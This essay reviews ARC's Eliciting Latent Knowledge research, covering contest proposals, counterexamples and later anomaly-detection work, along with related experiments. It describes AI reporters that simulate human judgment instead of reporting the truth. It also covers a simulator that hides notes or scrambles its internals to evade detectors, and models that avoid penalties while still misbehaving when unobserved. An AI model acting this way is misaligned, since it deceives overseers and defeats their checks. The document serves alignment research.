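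The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical as events, and the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone in both. The human simulator reports that it is gone in the first nine, because a person would see the screen going up, but then reports that it is safe in the tenth. The simulator's answer jumps because it has to infer the state of the world from the observations, and that inference may be discontinuous even if the observations depend smoothly on the world. For example, the minute hand of a clock moves smoothly as time passes, but the minutes read from its position jump from 59 to 0 at the top of the dial.

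A builder could turn this into a regularizer by looking for pairs of cases in which the predictor's states are close together, and penalizing the reporter if its answers are far apart. The questions would be about things people expect to vary smoothly, such as the positions and orientations of objects.

But two states can be close together even if they represent very different worlds. Suppose the predictor describes the world with a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the list but reverses the sentence's meaning. The direct translator has to change its answer, so it incurs the penalty. If the footage looks the same either way, the human simulator gives the same answer and incurs no penalty. The direct translator is therefore penalized for the same sensitivity to hidden facts that was supposed to earn it a reward for varied answers.

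A builder might respond by training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for instance so that its forecasts change gradually with its state. ARC doubted whether such a representation always exists. Even if it does, small differences in the world can lead to large ones. ARC's example is a ball whose momentum determines where it will be a few seconds later. If the ball is rolling towards the top of a ridge, for example, a slight difference in momentum determines whether it goes over or rolls back. The predictor can represent the momentum smoothly, but a truthful answer about the ball's later position still has to change abruptly.

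The screen example does show a real oddity in the human simulator's answers. But the strategy needs a measure of small changes under which the translator is reliably smoother than the human simulator, and ARC had neither seen nor found one.

### Other prize-winning strategies

Six winners proposed limiting how much of the predictor's state the reporter reads. Christiano and colleagues had already considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation behind the activations it uses. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later tears. A truthful reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the tear will show on camera. The new entries penalized the reporter for each activation it read, or for reading enough that another model could reconstruct the footage. The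 earlier counterexample works against these too, because it sometimes takes fewer activations to determine what people will believe than to determine the truth. A builder could instead fix in advance which activations the reporter reads for each question. That fails if the predictor keeps a running list of facts, since the diamond might appear anywhere on it.

Some entries proposed giving each of many reporters a random selection of activations, in the hope that some selections would allow translation but not simulation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular activations and simulation needs 10 others. If each activation has a 99.9% chance of being included, a selection includes all 1,000 a little over a third of the time, but it includes the simulator's 10 99% of the time. Nearly every selection that allows translation therefore also allows simulation.

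Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version would keep enough to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the footage and work out what a person would believe. The breaker answers that the compressor can simulate the person itself. It works out how likely a person would find each possible set of answers, and stores one set using the shortest code it can. This takes less space than anything a translator could use, because it discards every detail that means nothing to a person. This counterexample is weaker than most of the others. ARC conceded that the compressor's method might be infeasible, since the simplest version has to go through every possible world, and that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder.

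In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter on imagined changes to the world. People pick a question and a different answer, such as "the diamond is gone". The reporter makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that would lead it to give that answer, and the predictor recomputes everything that follows. The reporter then answers further questions without being told about the change, and people judge whether the answers fit together. They know the diamond is gone in this scenario, so they can catch a reporter that relies on the footage, even if the footage still shows a diamond.

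Demski saw that a human simulator could cheat by leaving itself a note in one corner of the predictor's state that describes the imagined change, then reading the note and simulating a person who knows about it. Writing a note may take a smaller change than altering the predictor's whole account of the diamond, in which case the search for the smallest change would favour it. Demski pointed out that a reporter that always looked in the same place would seem suspicious, and wondered whether that could lead to a fix. Random noise might erase a short note, but the reporter could guard against this by repeating the note in many places.

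The last family of proposals, from Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas, builds up to a powerful predictor by training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the one before, with a reporter for each. For a simple enough predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. After that, training penalizes only the difference between one reporter and the next, and a small update to an honest reporter should be simpler than a switch to human simulation. ARC compared this to the common hope among machine learning researchers that a system that learns honesty early will stay honest.

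The problem arises when a predictor adopts a completely new way of representing the world. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A predictor could track every cell, or it could track gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. It could start by giving the glider method a weight of only 1%, so its forecasts would barely change. But the translator would immediately need a complete set of rules for gliders, and if those rules are complex enough, adding a human simulator for that part is simpler. The result is a mixed reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a human for the rest.

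A builder could reply that the predictor would need its own way to convert between cells and gliders, and that the reporter could borrow it. The breaker then assumes that the predictor gains more by improving the glider method until it replaces the old one.

Some proposals outside the prize-winning families would train the reporter in simulated worlds, where programmers could look up the right answers. This would need a wide range of very realistic simulations, because a reporter that translates honestly in a crude simulation may not do so in the real world. More advanced AI could learn to produce better simulations, but people would then have to find out what the AI running the simulation knew, which is the original problem.

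## Whether possible failures should decide the research programme

Many of the counterexamples describe worlds that nobody claims are likely, yet under ARC's rules each one is enough to reject a proposal. Christiano and colleagues defend this standard mainly by arguing that alignment methods may fail suddenly. A method that relies on people catching an AI's tricks could work well until AI reaches roughly human level and break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. Experiments on weaker models might not reveal the problem beforehand. The researchers would rather find a method that works however large a model becomes and whatever it learns.

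Christiano and his co-authors also suspect that the worst case is easier to study, because one simple example on paper can rule out a method that must work in every case. A stricter goal also narrows the search if a solution exists. If no method works in every case, researchers who hold to this standard will reject methods that might have worked on the AI systems people actually build.

A reader raised a related objection in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's prize results. Xu had written that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that seemed to be a fundamental obstacle to any solution. The reader thought this was a mistake because it would exclude the most promising approaches. Many models fit the same data equally well, so choosing between them requires some assumption about their structure, and no such assumption holds for every possible model.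 For example, if real predictors usually store the position of each object in a recognisable form, a reporter could use this to find the diamond, but the breaker could defeat this reporter by imagining a predictor that stores positions in some other way.

This is a good reason to study the structure of real networks, but it doesn't show that worst-case ELK is impossible. A counterexample counts only if the predictor knows the answer and uses that knowledge in its forecasts. This requirement already restricts how the predictor can work, and a reporter might be able to exploit the restriction, though nobody has shown how.

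### The obfuscated simulator

The two sides argued most concretely over proposals to recognise a human simulator from its internals. A human simulator must model how people reason, so its activations should help predict other things about people. A builder could train a second network to read the reporter's activations and predict, for instance, how unsure a person would be about an answer, then penalise the reporter whenever the second network did well.

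ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that gives the same answers as before but whose inner workings are so scrambled that no other network can use them. The extreme version is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that would rewrite a program so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. ARC noted that many people think this is possible, and that simpler scrambling would defeat the actual proposals. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating the predictor's state, even a scrambled simulation may take less.

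One commenter objected that known methods of obfuscation are hopelessly slow, and quoted these figures:

| Program | Size after obfuscation | Time to run once |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether 32 inputs are all true | 11.6 gigabytes | 77 milliseconds |
| Standard encryption function (AES) | 18 petabytes | About 272 years |
| Multiply two 2-bit numbers (a different method) | 20 zettabytes of memory | About 130 million years |

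Christiano replied that if obfuscation is possible at all, it multiplies the computation a program needs by a factor that depends only on the level of security. The obfuscated human simulator therefore needs less computation than the direct translator whenever the translator needs more than that many times the computation of the original simulator. If the factor is a trillion, the breaker can choose a predictor for which direct translation needs more than a trillion times as much computation as human simulation.

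The commenter also suggested that obfuscated programs might have to be exponentially larger than the originals. The counterexample would still defeat the builder under ARC's rules, because the human simulator doesn't grow with the predictor and so the overhead of obfuscating it stays fixed. But with overheads like those in the table, the predictor might have to be larger than anything people could ever build, so this version of the counterexample is a weak forecast about real AI systems.

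The commenter accepted that the counterexample was good enough for the contest but still expected the builder to win in practice. The commenter argued that training shapes a network's activations so that the rest of the network can use them, and that a second network could presumably learn to use them too. Christiano agreed that it probably could, but said the proposals also need unscrambling the simulator to be easier than turning a direct translator into a human simulator. Otherwise, the penalty will fall on the translator too.

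Christiano's second argument doesn't depend on cryptography. People already struggle to understand the weights of large networks, and training that rewards a network for being incomprehensible could quickly make this much worse. This seems the more serious worry for real systems, because the builder's own penalty creates that reward.

### What ARC concluded in 2022

Before the contest, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. After it, Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem at "maybe" one in three. Christiano and Xu may not have been estimating quite the same thing, so the lower figure doesn't show that the contest made ARC more pessimistic. Xu wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had revealed no fundamental obstacle.

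ARC was more confident that better training data would not be enough. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault and try to fool other people who are watching. Suppose people could think of 100 software flaws. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks three others notices nothing wrong. The operator supplies the correct answer for training, so a reporter that imitates the observer answers incorrectly. A reporter that simulates someone checking all 100 flaws answers correctly, but it still fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

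Christiano and colleagues also considered searching for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and having people adopt it before labelling the data. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people couldn't use it to answer questions about either.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) sees a similar limit in the training of current AI systems. Developers can penalize the bad behaviour they notice, but a model may learn to avoid the penalty instead of the behaviour. Training based only on a model's behaviour cannot distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only when misbehaviour would be caught, if both act the same way in training.

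### From reporters to explanations

By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center had moved to a different approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would first find out why the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond in ordinary cases, then check whether the same explanation applies in each new case. Normally the picture stays the same because the camera keeps picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would count as an anomaly, because the normal explanation is that small disturbances can't rearrange the atoms, whereas here a large disturbance happened to leave them arranged as before.

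This approach no longer requires people to label cases they don't understand, but it requires a precise definition of an explanation, a way to test whether an explanation applies to a given case, and a way to find explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought there was a good chance that finding them would prove impossible. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* offers some hope, because a formal definition and a way to check explanations would turn finding them into a search with an easily computed objective. Such a search can still be far too slow, as guessing an encryption key is. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who worked at ARC for a little over a year describes the problems that led to scepticism about the whole plan.

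ARC then settled on a narrower goal, which Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) describe in *Competing with sampling*. They want to predict a network's average behaviour better by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs. One use would be to train a model against an estimate of how often it causes a catastrophe. Random sampling is a poor way to get this estimate. If one input in a billion leads to catastrophe, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

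The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher's personal account, uses prime factors to illustrate the difference between sampling and ARC's kind of estimator. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the assumptions that the scores balance out and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. It therefore corrects only for the numbers already checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

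The estimator does not rely on the assumption that unseen cases resemble those already seen, but a builder who trains a reporter only on cases that people understand does.

So far the method works on untrained networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports that ARC can estimate the average output of simple layered networks with random weights without running the networks. When the layers are wide, the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. Hilton compares this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, handling trained networks, to be much harder.

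The obfuscated simulator is an absurdly impractical counterexample, but it has also had a lasting effect on what ARC works on. According to the 2026 account, if someone could obfuscate a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms. The same account describes anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner", and its author can't say how the method would work.

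Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, bets that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first claim is very likely true and the second is more likely false than true. ARC still can't explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

In the comments on that announcement, Christiano says that success would let people estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. The estimate would jump when a model started trying to take over, unless the model could do so in a way that no investigation would reveal, which is another case of covert tampering. To deal with this, the estimator would have to refer to the causes of what people observe, and Christiano says that this work remains to be done.

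Christiano now defends the programme by estimating how likely it is to be needed and to succeed. The estimates are a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time. Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This argument is more modest than the one for the worst-case standard and easier to accept, because ARC's research is treated as a backup and nobody has to reject methods that will probably work.

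Other large research groups have taken the opposite approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announces that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

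### Experiments on trained models

No experiment can refute a claim that a failure is possible, but experiments can show whether anything like it happens in practice. The research group EleutherAI trained language models that answer as accurately as they can when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors that use a model's internal features to flag cases that differ from those in training. On some tasks, the detectors distinguished these cases well from ordinary ones.

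This is some evidence that a change in how a model reaches its answers can leave detectable traces. The task is much easier than the diamond vault problem, though, because nobody interferes with a sensor, and the name that triggers the unreliable rule is plainly visible, so a detector could succeed by responding to the name.

A more recent experiment bears on a contest idea that the Alignment Research Center calls extrapolating to better evaluators. Suppose H(1), H(2), ..., H(N) are increasingly careful human evaluators. A builder trains the reporter on all their judgments, hoping it will then report the truth. But it may instead learn to imitate H(M), an evaluator somewhat better than H(N) who still misses some tampering.

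The builder can label each judgment with the number of the evaluator who made it. A reporter that imitates H(M) then does badly, because it has to reproduce the mistakes of the earlier evaluators. After training, the builder asks for the judgment of an evaluator with a much higher number. ARC objects that the reporter may have learned how people produced the data for each label. If no real evaluator could have the new number, the reporter may treat the label as an accident, as in Christiano's counterexample to hypothetical sensors.

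*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting one, with *s* between 0.5 and 1.5. A label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, from 33% for the lowest *s* to 100% for the highest. The researchers then tested the model with a label of 0%, which had not appeared in training, and compared it with models trained without labels or with shuffled labels.

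| Model | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The false-positive rate appears to be the share of all problems on which the model accepted a wrong answer. About half of the answers were wrong, so a rate near 48% means the model accepted nearly all the wrong ones. The results with correct labels are averages over nine training runs that varied widely. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

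The reward makes this an easier test than the one in ARC's counterexample. Whenever *s* was below 1, which was about half the time, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it. The model could therefore learn during training to answer truthfully when the label was low, and the 0% label only required it to continue the pattern. Without labels, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer both earned 1 point on average, so that model had little incentive to change.

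A second experiment comes closer to the contest idea, because none of the evaluators in training was a good one. Harris and colleagues trained another model on political writing with four slants, two progressive and two conservative, and labelled each example with its slant. They then asked the model for writing that an unbiased evaluator would approve. It was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so it did not have to learn even-handedness from scratch. The labels prevented a little under half of the drop that the slanted examples caused without them. The grader was an AI model closely related to the one that wrote the training examples, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication.

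They also discuss an objection much like Christiano's, that a model may ignore a label describing an evaluation nobody could carry out. They expect the model to give such labels some weight, because labels are a useful source of information during training, but say they are uncertain. Neither experiment settles this, because the evaluators described, a strict marker of sums and an unbiased editor, could both plausibly exist. A direct test would need a model that has learned which evaluators exist, a label describing an evaluator that could not exist, and questions that every evaluator in training gets wrong but the researchers can answer.
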